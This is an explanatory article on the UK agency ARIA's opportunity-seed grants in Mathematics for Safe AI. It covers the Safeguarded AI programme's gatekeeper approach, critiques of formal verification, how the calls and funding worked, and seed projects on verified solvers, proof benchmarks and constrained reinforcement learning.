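# ARIA's opportunity seeds in Mathematics for Safe AI

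## What are the seeds for, and how do they differ from the Safeguarded AI programme?

Opportunity seeds are grants of up to £500,000 for single exploratory research projects. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds speculative research, awards them in its chosen fields. Fifteen are in Mathematics for Safe AI, which is based on the idea that mathematical proof can show an AI system is safe where testing cannot. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme came from the same field, and the seeds fund work outside that programme.

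### How ARIA funds research

ARIA leaves most decisions about what to fund to its Programme Directors, whom it appoints for three years with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) traces this model to ARPA, the American defence research agency. Each Director defines an "opportunity space", a research area described in a short document of beliefs and observations. The area has to be under-explored, ready for new people or money, and important if the beliefs are true.

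ARIA funds work within an opportunity space through programmes and seeds. A programme is a coordinated set of projects with a shared technical goal and, according to ARIA's *Funding* page, total funding of £10 million to £100 million. The Director actively manages the programme and can redirect the "Creators", ARIA's word for the researchers it funds. A seed funds one team to pursue its own idea.

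ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), the January 2025 call for Mathematics for Safe AI, invited ideas that might challenge assumptions, open new lines of research or take a step towards a new capability. ARIA ruled out projects likely to happen without its support. One of its criteria was whether promising first results would make it want to put in more money, so a seed is a cheap initial test of an uncertain idea. ARIA's examples of welcome projects included good-faith criticism of the thinking behind both the opportunity space and Safeguarded AI.

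### The beliefs behind the area

Those premises are the work of David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin before becoming a Programme Director. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, set out three beliefs:

- Future AI will be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation, so society needs new technology to certify that AI systems acting in the physical world bring their benefits without the harms.
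- Such systems may exploit situations beyond human experience, so testing will not be reliable enough for certification. Mathematical proof offers a neglected foundation for it.
- People will eventually be able to build world models, meaning mathematical descriptions of how some part of the world behaves, that humans can audit and that cover the physical and social conditions of human flourishing.

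Dalrymple's case against relying on tests, in the accessible edition of *Mathematics for Safe AI*, rests partly on two games of Go. In one, DeepMind's AlphaGo shocked professionals with an inventive 37th move against the former world champion Lee Se-dol. In the other, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat an AI system considered stronger than AlphaGo. Pelrine had learned that the system failed to detect when its opponent was about to capture a ring-shaped group of its stones. A program can thus be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that an adversary can find. By Dalrymple's count, fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to the alternative to testing, proof and similar methods.

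The 2023 document acknowledges that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, and aims instead for certified solutions to particular ambitious tasks.

### A world model, a specification and a proof

For example, suppose an AI system reads the temperature of a water tank once a minute and switches a heater on or off. In the world model, the water warms by between 1 and 4 degrees a minute with the heater on, and cools by between 1 and 3 with it off. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, is that no reading may exceed 50 degrees. The system switches the heater on only when the reading is 46 degrees or below.

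The proof has two cases. If a reading is 46 degrees or less, the water can gain at most 4 degrees before the next reading, which is therefore at most 50. If a reading is between 46 and 50, the heater is off and the water cools. So if the water starts at 50 degrees or below, every later reading will also be 50 or below, however long the tank runs and whatever the exact gains and losses are. A thousand test runs would have shown this only for those runs.

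Formal verification means constructing a proof of this kind and having a computer check it. If the controller is a large neural network, nobody may be able to prove directly that it never heats above 46 degrees. An engineer can instead put a checker between the network and the heater to block any action that lacks a valid safety proof. Dalrymple (2024) called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis. An untrusted AI can do the hard work of finding a proof, because a small, simple program can check it. Dalrymple's specifications were also more ambitious than a temperature limit. For example, one caps the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

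*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the wider family of such approaches. Joar Skalse, one of the two lead authors, later received a seed.

### What if the model is wrong?

The argument about the tank depends on the heater adding between 1 and 4 degrees a minute. If a fault makes the heater add 6 degrees in a minute, the water reaches 52 even though the proof is still valid.

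In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects to the whole approach on the grounds that proofs hold for systems of symbols, and a physical machine is not one. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they had no guarantee that it would land safely or that its computer had no defective transistors. According to one analysis Dickson cites, programming failures account for about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission, so verifying the code does not address the other 80%.

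Biology looks harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading 2022 simulation covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also said the necessary biological modelling was wildly beyond the state of the art.

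Nora Ammann, who was then working under Dalrymple on Safeguarded AI, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She grants that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but a model can be true without being exact. The tank model gives a range for the next temperature, and the proof holds as long as the real temperature falls inside it. A model that errs on the safe side in this way is called a sound overapproximation. For the virus, she suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus in, it cannot infect, so nobody has to simulate a body. Because this test also errs on the safe side, it would reject some useful gene therapies.

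Her other safeguard is a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming data with the model and hands control to a more cautious backup when they disagree. In the tank, a jump of 6 degrees from a reading of 30 would reveal the fault harmlessly, but from 46 the first sign of trouble would be a reading of 52. Monitoring therefore helps most with errors that can be detected early enough for the backup to act.

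Agustín Martínez Suñé, who also later received a seed, corrected Dickson on a separate point. He said the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because a specification may allow a small probability of harm.

These replies answer the logical objection but not the practical one, which is that a range can be so wide that it is true but useless. Showing that water stays between freezing and boiling, for example, proves nothing about 50 degrees. Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, dismissed as "risible" the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. The same rejoinder treats monitoring as pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. That is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is.

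Hatfield-Dodds's stronger complaint was that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann herself excludes chatbots, chaotic systems and problems that depend on what individual people do. She argues that electrical grids, supply chains and secure software would be valuable enough. She may be right, but modelling those is much less ambitious than modelling everything that human flourishing depends on.

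### Where the programme stopped and the seeds began

Safeguarded AI set out to build the gatekeeper and show it working. The 2024 thesis divided the work into three Technical Areas (TAs). TA1 would create a common language and software platform for writing world models and specifications, and for checking proofs. Its subdivision TA1.1 would develop the underlying theory. TA2 would adapt frontier AI models to help write the world models, find the proofs and train controllers that could pass the check. TA3 would try the result in areas such as electricity grids or clinical trials.

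ARIA's January 2025 seed call excluded ideas within the scope of Safeguarded AI, which belonged in the programme's own calls. But its first example of a welcome project was a small, self-contained prototype of a Safeguarded AI workflow, perhaps for environments as complex as Atari games. ARIA also welcomed teaching materials about TA1. A seed could evidently share the programme's subject as long as it stood alone and the programme did not need it as a component.

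The lists of recipients show how thin the line was. Three of the people named on the 15 seeds in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* also lead projects among the 22 that ARIA's *Funded projects* page gives for TA1.1:

| Researcher | Project in TA1.1 | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Learning-theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda |
| Sam Staton | Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI | GFlowNet-Steered Probabilistic Program Synthesis for Safer AI |
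| Mirco Giacobbe | Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification |

Staton and Giacobbe share their seeds with other researchers, and the titles suggest a move from theory towards more applied work. Kosoy's two titles are nearly the same, though the grants may fund different parts of a long research agenda. By September 2026, ARIA had marked Kosoy's programme project as closed and the other two as active. Martínez Suñé also connects the seeds to the programme, as he is now its Science and Technology Lead, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

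### How the boundary moved

TA2 was meant to be the programme's major investment in machine learning, with £18 million for a single non-profit organisation. ARIA published the final call, *Safeguarded AI: TA2 Phase 2*, in June 2025, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's November interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new frontier model had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. He had also come to think that, more likely than not, no applicant would win.

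The programme shifted its focus to its tools instead. TA1 had focused on controlling physical systems, and Dalrymple widened it to include software and hardware verification, among other things. His leading idea for a first demonstration of its value was a formally verified firewall that would protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

In its January call, ten months before the pivot, ARIA gave verified software and verifiably secure hardware as examples of what a seed might fund. After the pivot, both fell within the programme, so if ARIA had reissued the call unchanged, its exclusion rule would have excluded some of its own examples. The seeds already awarded on these subjects were now closely related to the programme's main work.

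The pivot also made the programme less exposed to Dickson's objection. He agrees that proofs hold for systems of symbols, and software is such a system, so the programme now depends much less on a faithful model of the physical world. ARIA did not give this as a reason for the pivot. Dalrymple cited the need for results sooner and the faster feedback that information technology allows.

Early in 2026 Dalrymple became a Technical Advisor after almost three years in charge, and Ammann succeeded him as Programme Director. She had been involved since the programme began, and had left the leadership of the research organisation PIBBSS to join ARIA, as she explained in *New executive team and board*. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, moved the £18 million into tools and made cybersecurity the first field of application. In it, she also gave up on early international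 agreement to use gatekeepers, which she now considered less likely, and aimed instead to make society more resilient.

Ammann's thesis also renumbered the Technical Areas, so "TA2" means machine learning in documents from before the pivot and applications in the thesis. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects under the new TA2, to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Since ARIA merged the research areas in August 2026, it has listed both the programme and the seeds under Trust Everything, Everywhere.

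## How did the calls work, and how much money was on offer?

ARIA introduced opportunity seeds early in 2024, starting with Nature Computes Better, its research area for new kinds of computing, according to ARIA's *Live seed funding, plants and robots*. The call for Mathematics for Safe AI came a year later. ARIA lists 15 projects from that area. Together, these could have cost at most £7.5 million. As of December 2026, the area has no open call.

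### The 2025 call

Applicants had four weeks, from mid-January to 11 February 2025. ARIA asked for a proposal of no more than three pages, which it hoped would take two or three hours to write. The proposal had to answer five questions: what the applicants wanted to do, why it mattered to science or technology, why nobody had done it yet, how they would do it, and why they were the right people. A separate form covered the budget, the timeline and two or three milestones, for which rough estimates were enough. ARIA drew up its shortlist from the proposals, so an applicant with a good idea and a vague budget could still be shortlisted.

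ARIA planned to announce the shortlist on 27 February, have the Programme Director meet everyone on it, and give its final decisions on 7 March, 24 days after applications closed.

A project could cost between £10,000 and £500,000 and last up to 24 months. The £500,000 limit included VAT and overheads, such as a university's charge for buildings and administration. ARIA preferred the main researchers to spend at least half their time on the project, ideally 80%. It also told applicants to ask for more money if that would get the work done faster.

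Companies, charities, universities, students and individuals with no institution could apply. More than half of the costs and working time normally had to be in the UK, although ARIA could make an exception for a project that would significantly benefit the country. The recipients include overseas organisations such as Galois, an American software company, and Cross Labs, a Japanese research institute that shares its seed with a researcher at the University of Hertfordshire.

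By default, recipients had to let anyone use their results. Written work would carry a CC-BY licence, which permits reuse with credit, and software the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which also allow commercial use. ARIA would not fund anyone who wanted exclusive rights. Open release suits theorems and benchmarks, which are worth little unless other researchers can check or run them, but it suits a start-up less well because competitors could copy what it built with the money.

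### What ARIA was looking for

ARIA's list of example projects was broad. Besides the prototypes, teaching materials, verified software and hardware, and good-faith criticism mentioned above, it included:

- benchmarks for AI systems that help with formal verification, for instance by proving theorems or by translating ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check;
- mathematical theories of how AI systems train, or of how they represent information internally;
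- definitions of "harm", or of the boundaries of a system that people want to protect, that are precise enough to use in a specification;
- events, training and other efforts to build a research community;
- "adversarial collaborations", in which people who disagree about the area's assumptions design a study together.

Some of this work was at an early stage. ARIA pointed to two existing mathematical treatments that might help define harm, for example, but noted that they were not yet compatible with each other.

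ARIA judged proposals on three criteria. The first was importance, meaning whether success would teach or demonstrate something that mattered and might justify further funding. The second was whether the team could deliver, which ARIA would judge from the team's knowledge of the problem, plan and motivation, but not its credentials. The third was relevance to ARIA, meaning that the work was unlikely to happen otherwise and might bring people with different skills into the field.

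A proposal did not have to do well on all three, because ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning to be outstanding in some respects and weaker in others. ARIA wanted strange proposals with one great strength, and an average score would tend to rank these below proposals with no serious weakness.

### Who made the decisions

ARIA (2024) set out the procedure for all its seed calls in *ARIA opportunity seed project review and selection process*. Staff first checked each applicant's identity and looked for security risks and conflicts of interest. They also removed proposals that broke the format rules or were clearly out of scope. The Programme Director and at least one other expert, usually from inside ARIA, then scored the remaining proposals.

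The scores were advisory. No reviewer could advance or reject a proposal, and nobody added the scores up or used them to rank proposals. After a discussion with the reviewers, the Director drew up a shortlist and met the shortlisted applicants, typically online for 30 minutes. The Director then recommended projects to ARIA's chief executive, who made the final decision.

In 2025 that Director was Dalrymple, so one person had great influence over which ideas received money. ARIA argues that a Director needs freedom to serve the research area, but it placed several checks on that freedom. Directors had to justify their choices internally, and ARIA's leadership approved the outside reviewers. A Director with a real or perceived conflict of interest had to hand the proposal to another Director without seeing it. This last rule matters in a small field. For example, Skalse and Dalrymple were both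 lead authors on the 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI. If ARIA counted that as a conflict, another Director would have had to handle Skalse's proposal.

These checks protect better against favouritism than against Dalrymple overlooking flaws in his own thesis. ARIA invited criticism of the thesis, but Dalrymple would normally judge whether a critical proposal was worth funding, and the conflict rules cover relationships with people, not attachment to ideas. None of the 15 projects is identified as a critique in its title. That is weak evidence of bias, since ARIA may have received few critical proposals, and a project can test an assumption without mentioning it in the title.

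### How many awards, and how much money?

ARIA initially expected to fund around 10 projects. After the call closed, it promised to name the recipients "in the coming weeks", but it did not introduce them publicly until 23 October 2025, the date on a copy of its home page, *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*. That was seven and a half months after the planned decision date. The decisions may still have been on time, because ARIA notified applicants privately and then had to carry out checks and sign agreements, which it aimed to do within six weeks.

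The projects announced in October must have come from the 2025 call, because ARIA had not yet opened its later "rolling" call, which had no closing date. In mid-November, ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page showed no seed call. ARIA's notice *Rolling Opportunity Seed Funding* (2025) appeared on a jobs site on 27 November. By June 2026, ARIA listed 15 projects in Mathematics for Safe AI without saying which call each came from. One could have come from the rolling call, but the list contains no evidence of this.

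The list does not give the size of the awards either, but under the terms of the call, fifteen awards would total between £150,000 and £7.5 million. The true total is probably well below the upper limit, because ARIA expected most projects to ask for less than the £500,000 maximum. The upper limit is about 13% of the £59 million for Safeguarded AI and less than half of the cancelled £18 million TA2 award.

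ARIA publishes the value of individual contracts and grants above £25,000 in its quarterly spending reports. For the quarter that began in April 2026, ARIA (2026) recorded a 12-month grant of £375,683 to University College London in Scoping Our Planet, a research area concerned with measuring the climate. The entry names this opportunity space rather than a programme, which suggests the grant is a seed. The amount gives an idea of what a seed project can cost, though fieldwork and instruments may make climate research more expensive than mathematics.

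ARIA allows applicants to submit two different proposals to the same call, and to seek both seed and programme funding. Nikolay Malkin, a machine-learning researcher, appears on two of the 15 seeds, one at Oxford and one at Edinburgh. Three of the seed researchers also lead projects in the Safeguarded AI programme, which the rules allow.

ARIA supervises seeds less closely than programme projects. According to ARIA, recipients meet the Programme Director or a member of the Director's team at least once a quarter and can attend workshops and events.

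### What the rolling call changed

ARIA's call document for the new scheme, *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026), is dated 28 January 2026, but the scheme was already running by then. The document includes guidance for people who applied in November and December 2025 on when to expect an answer. ARIA described the scheme as an experiment and opened it to four research areas: Mathematics for Safe AI, Nature Computes Better, Scoping Our Planet and Scalable Neural Interfaces (technology that connects to the brain). Much changed under the new scheme, but the funding range stayed at £10,000 to £500,000.

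| | 2025 call | Rolling call |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 11 February 2025 | None |
| Planned decision | 24 days after the deadline | By the end of the month after submission |
| Main proposal | Up to three pages | Five answers, up to 1,150 words in total |
| Longest project | 24 months | 36 months |
| Meeting with the Director | Everyone on the shortlist | Only if the Director needs to clarify something |
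| Final approval | Chief executive | Chief technology officer |

The rolling call mainly helped researchers by letting them apply when an idea was ready. Anyone who missed the February 2025 deadline had to wait nine months for another opening. Under the rolling call, applicants would hear back within about two months if they submitted at the start of a month, and within about one month if they submitted at the end.

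ARIA also reduced its own work in reviewing proposals. ARIA (2025) revised its review rules to add a quality check that could eliminate a proposal before the expert review. A technical member of staff carried out this check and the Programme Director reviewed it. ARIA stated that it would not give unsuccessful applicants feedback. An applicant could therefore fail without speaking to the Director or learning why, which makes it hard to improve an idea and try again. This is a drawback in a scheme meant for newcomers and people with unusual backgrounds, although ARIA may have needed to limit its work in this way to review proposals every month.

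To be fair to everyone, ARIA also bars Programme Directors from meeting potential applicants one to one while a call is open. In 2025 this restriction lasted four weeks. If ARIA applied it to a rolling call, which has no closing date, then for as long as the scheme lasted nobody could discuss an idea one to one with the Director before applying.

ARIA became more open to commercial work. The 2025 call covered only "pre-commercial" science and technology, while the rolling call also covered projects close to the market. The rolling call's document contains no general duty to release results openly. Such a duty would have been awkward for a company developing, say, a brain implant. ARIA also tightened its wording on location, saying it would fund work outside the UK only in "exceptional circumstances".

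The boundary with Safeguarded AI was less clear than before. ARIA again excluded ideas that targeted a programme's goals, but it linked to the first Safeguarded AI thesis for those goals, and that thesis predated the pivot. ARIA also sent applicants back to the 2025 call for examples of suitable seeds. The Mathematics for Safe AI page still directed them there in June 2026, a month after Ammann's revised thesis.

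### The merger of August 2026

On 3 August 2026 ARIA replaced its research areas with seven broader ones. Kathleen Fisher, who had become chief executive about six months earlier, explained in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that she had seen Programme Directors in different areas repeatedly arrive at the same technologies and engineering problems. Broader areas would let several Directors work side by side on related ideas.

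Mathematics for Safe AI became part of Trust Everything, Everywhere, an existing area led by another Programme Director, Alex Obadia. Its premise is that people and machines need new ways to establish trust, including in the physical world. Fisher promised that every live project would continue as planned, so the merger did not cut short any of the 15 seeds.

The change matters more for new Directors than for Dalrymple, who spent the first months at ARIA defining a research area and could then fund work that supported or challenged the beliefs behind it. New Directors will join an area that ARIA has already defined, so they can start looking for researchers on their first day. This saves them time but leaves them less freedom to define a field as specific as Mathematics for Safe AI.

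Trust Everything, Everywhere also has its own seeds, which are easy to confuse with the 15. Obadia's area held a separate call from 22 June to 27 July 2026, before the merger. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for prospective applicants, the call offered up to £500,000 per project for up to three years, and ARIA expected to make around 10 awards. ARIA went on to make 11 awards.

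ARIA describes these eleven projects as an attempt to start a field of machine verification in the physical world. "Verification" here means checking that a physical object or signal is genuine, not formal verification. One project looks for a signature that a living organism would keep in its genome as it reproduces and mutates. Another would let underwater robots derive a shared secret from the sound of their surroundings. ARIA's website lists the eleven under "Alex's portfolio" and the other group under a separate tab, "Nora's portfolio", named after Nora Ammann.

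### What is open in December 2026?

The rolling call was still accepting proposals in Mathematics for Safe AI in June 2026. By 24 November, ARIA listed six open calls, all for programmes. ARIA had reserved the right to close any area to applications at any time. The merger would have been a natural time to close this one, but ARIA may have done so earlier or later. On 30 November, ARIA published an article titled "Opportunity seeds: two years on, what we have learnt". In early December, its page for seeds in Trust Everything, Everywhere still had no link for new applicants.

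Two programmes in the merged area accept proposals on a rolling basis and review them every quarter. Safeguarded AI offers roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. That is at least five times the maximum seed, but ARIA expects software fit for real use, so this funding can't replace a seed for someone with an untested idea.

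Scaling Trust, Obadia's £49.8 million programme, comes closer. It develops tools that let AI agents deal with one another securely when they have no reason to trust each other. Its fundamental research track offers awards of £100,000 to £3 million and includes work on turning security that has only held up in practice into provable guarantees. A mathematician could get a seed-sized grant there, but only for research that serves the programme's goal.

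## What do the seeds on verification, planning and structured reasoning try to do?

Nine of the 15 seeds work on parts of Dalrymple's original proposal, which combines a world model, a specification and a proof. Four are about verifying software or hardware. The other five aim to produce models or constraints that people can read and computers can check. ARIA lists only each project's title and the people running it, so anyone looking for a seed's results has to match papers to it by author and subject.

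### Solvers that prove their answers

Ciaran McCreesh of the University of Glasgow runs End-to-End Verification for Constraint Programming. In constraint programming, a user writes down a set of decisions, the options for each and the rules they must obey. A general-purpose program called a solver looks for a combination of options that obeys the rules. McIlree (2026) gives the example of a five-day roster for four doctors in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Constraint Propagation Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis that McCreesh supervised. Each doctor has a day shift, a night shift or no shift on each day, which allows about 3.5 billion rosters before any rules apply. One rule might be that nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift.

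Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. McIlree quotes an account of a 2014 competition in which a third of the solvers gave at least one. If a solver produces a bad roster, anyone can find the mistake by comparing it with the rules, but a claim that no roster is possible is much harder to check. McCreesh argues that ordinary testing fails to find these bugs and that formal methods require too many resources to use in practice. The alternative is proof logging, in which the solver writes out a proof along with each answer and a separate, simpler program checks the proof.

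For example, suppose three tasks, A, B and C, have to fit into two slots that hold one task each. Let A1 be 1 if task A goes into slot 1 and 0 if it does not, and so on for the others. Every task needs a slot, so:

- A1 + A2 ≥ 1
- B1 + B2 ≥ 1
- C1 + C2 ≥ 1

No slot can hold more than one task, so:

- A1 + B1 + C1 ≤ 1
- A2 + B2 + C2 ≤ 1

Adding the first three lines shows that the six numbers sum to at least 3, and adding the last two shows that they sum to at most 2. A schedule would therefore require 3 ≤ 2, so none exists. A checker can confirm the additions without trusting the solver or knowing how it found them. The advantage over trying every assignment grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 20 tasks and 19 slots, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ ways to assign the tasks, but the proof only adds up 39 inequalities.

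*Justifying All Differences Using Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning* (Elffers, Gocht and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of arithmetic to rules that require several decisions to all be different. *An Auditable Constraint Programming Solver* (Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström) later described a complete solver that logs its proofs for a checker called VeriPB.

This work predates the seed, whose title includes "end-to-end" verification. A VeriPB proof covers only the inequalities. A wrong answer could still pass if the software that turned the roster into inequalities dropped a rule, or if the checker had a bug. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) closed both gaps for a related kind of optimisation problem. It combined CakePB, a formally verified checker, with a verified front end that translates between the original problem and the inequalities. Constraint programming is harder because a single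 rule can express more, such as that a route must visit every city once or that one number must be the product of two others. McIlree shows how to log proofs for both kinds of rule, but lists verified problem representations under future work, which suggests that the translation step was still a gap in March 2026.

*Proof Logging for Projected Enumeration (and Counting?) Problems in VeriPB* (McCreesh, Nordström and colleagues, 2026), the latest paper from the seed's holder, extends VeriPB and CakePB so that a solver can prove it has listed every solution. Existing proof logs were unsuitable because they allow shortcuts that lose solutions. For instance, if two doctors are interchangeable, a solver can decide which of them takes the first night shift. This doesn't affect whether a roster exists, but it omits valid rosters from the list. The code is public as University of Glasgow's *ciaranm/glasgow-constraint-solver*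 (2026). The paper fits the seed's subject, but ARIA's list does not show whether the seed funded it.

Other groups are doing similar work to McCreesh's. *End-to-End Certified Graph Colouring* (Dold, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriPB and CakePB to certify a leading solver for graph colouring, another classic problem, with only moderate extra computing time. *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs* (Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues) presents a verified checker built specifically for constraint programming. *LeanCSP* (Manrique and Szeider, 2026) instead uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. Users can prove once that a simplification is valid for a whole family of problems, and then check the solver's answer to each one. In the best case, the proven simplifications cut the solver's search effort by a factor of 20 million.

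Verified answers look achievable for many problems, with or without this seed, but they depend on somebody writing down the right rules. If a hospital forgets to require a senior doctor on every night shift, even a perfect solver can prove that a dangerous roster is optimal.

### Benchmarks for AI that verifies software

Two seeds build benchmarks for AI systems that write proofs about software. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that benchmarks influence what AI companies try to improve, so a good one can raise performance as well as measure it.

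Jason Gross holds the SFBench seed with Theorem, a company working on AI and software verification, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Gross led the work behind Theorem's *lf-lean*, published in February 2026. It appears to be the first part of the benchmark, because the web address of its data contained "sfbench-pt1". The task was to translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook of 1,276 formal statements, from Rocq into Lean, a newer language of the same kind.

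A program called rocq-dove reads each original Rocq statement and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so people do not have to write a separate correctness test for each one. An AI agent then writes the Lean version, an existing tool converts it back into Rocq, and the agent must prove that the result is equivalent to the original. A grader rejects proofs that rely on unsupported assumptions.

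Two types of data are equivalent if a program can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This test is too weak for theorems because it makes all true statements equivalent. For example, "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the parts of each statement to correspond.

The agents translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without human help. The other 39 depended on six very hard ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The main obstacle was that more than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones. Agents never succeeded when they had to translate more than nine of these earlier statements in the same attempt. Theorem solved this by giving the agents verified translations of the earlier statements.

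The 97% measures the whole system, so it is of little use for comparing models. Theorem used a mixture of unnamed models and tried hard statements repeatedly with different set-ups. Its claim of a 350-fold speed-up is rough. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and leave out the work of building rocq-dove. The estimate of 2.5 years for human provers relies on a historical rate of 2,558 lines of verified program per person per year. At that rate, the estimate fits the 6,000 lines of the original, but Theorem attributes it to the 215,000 lines of proof, which would take 84 years.

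*Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) gives another "very big" caveat: the strict equivalence test pushes models towards copying the structure of the original, so the Lean code is not what a Lean programmer would write. Students who want a more natural version can use *Software Foundations in Lean*, a separate project that has finished two volumes. A translation proved equivalent also keeps any errors in the original, which matters a lot for a company translating old software but little for a textbook.

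Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn of Galois hold the FV-Spec seed. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026), which Dodds co-wrote, almost certainly presents the seed's benchmark, although it does not mention the grant. The team built the benchmark from property-based tests that programmers had already written for ordinary software. A conventional test checks one case, for example that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. A property-based test checks a general rule on many random inputs, for example that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Formal verification would prove the same rule for every input. The tests were written with Hypothesis, a Python tool that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of guaranteed safe AI, helped to develop.

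Dougherty and colleagues collected 54,345 tests from public code, but most were copies, largely from versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The released collection has 7,413 distinct tests from 497 code repositories. AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 translated 2,623 of these into Lean, often in several versions, which produced 9,415 challenges. Each challenge contains theorems without proofs. A model has to prove or disprove every theorem, and Lean checks the result. Extra assumptions can make a theorem trivial, so the scoring records any that a model adds, but they do not automatically fail the answer.

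The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on 100 easy and 100 hard challenges. On average, the models solved 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in June 2026, so these scores are probably out of date. The easy and hard labels are also approximate. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted which challenges would be hard, and about 70% of its predictions matched Sonnet 4.6's performance.

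The quality of the translations is a more serious problem. In 41% of the challenges, a placeholder stands in for the Lean version of the program, so a proof shows little about what the code does. Even a complete translation can be wrong. One test came from software that stores alerts, where a new alert replaces any old one with the same reference and a cancellation deletes it. In the Lean version, alerts have no content and the program only adds them to a list. The resulting theorem is true but useless as a check on the real software, but it scored 0.75 out of 1 on the benchmark's automatic measure of faithfulness, above the median of 0.65.

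Other benchmarks suggest that writing the right theorem is often harder than producing valid Lean. In *VeriBench* (2026), the AI agents Codex and Claude Code have to state the theorems as well as prove them. Every file they wrote was valid Lean, but by the benchmark's estimate their theorems covered at most about 16% of what the reference theorems did. Utopia Group's *VeriSoftBench* tests only proving, using 500 existing theorems from 23 Lean projects. In results published in February 2026, the best model proved 41% of them in up to eight attempts when given only the relevant background, and 35% when given the full project.

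AI systems have since verified much larger pieces of software. Lean (2026) reported in June that a general-purpose AI had converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean without human help. The AI also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful but narrow, since a program that left every file unchanged could satisfy it too. A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software underneath it. Dougherty and colleagues cite a verified Lean compression library for which random testing exposed a memory bug in the supporting software that runs Lean programs.

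Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham hold a seed called Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification. ARIA's list gives no method or results for it. Such a project could, for example, address rounding. A proof may treat the numbers in a neural network as exact, but the chip rounds them, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

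### Constraints on what an AI system does

Agustín Martínez Suñé's seed at Oxford, SafePlanBench and Logically Constrained Reinforcement Learning, is about AI systems that choose sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer can penalize a dangerous action, but the system may still take it if the reward is larger than the penalty. For example, a warehouse robot that loses 10 points for driving through a crowded walkway but gains 12 for the faster delivery will learn to drive through. A logical constraint forbids the action regardless of the reward.

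Researchers often write such constraints in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Stay out of the walkway until it is clear" becomes a short formula that a person can read and a computer can check. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), also from Oxford, presents a way to train one system to follow many such formulas, including new ones. But the formulas can be easy to get wrong. In the standard logic, "A until B" also requires B to happen at some point, so a robot waiting beside a walkway that never clears would break the rule even if it never moved.

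Designers can enforce a constraint with a "shield", which, like a gatekeeper, blocks any action that could lead to a violation. The shield has to predict what each action could lead to, so Imperial College London's outline for a 2026 tutorial limits the guarantees to cases where the "safety dynamics" are known. Critics found the same dependence on an accurate world model in the wider programme. *SPoRt*, by Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, offers a weaker guarantee for cases without such a model. It starts from behaviour already known to be safe and limits how far the new behaviour can depart from it, which puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

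The SafePlanBench half of the seed presumably measures whether AI systems make safe plans. Such a test is needed. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems and found that this consistently halved the performance of four leading models of the time. The models did badly both when they wrote the plan themselves and when they translated the problem into a formal language for a conventional planner. The second result matters more here, because the planner will follow a constraint even if the model has mistranslated it.

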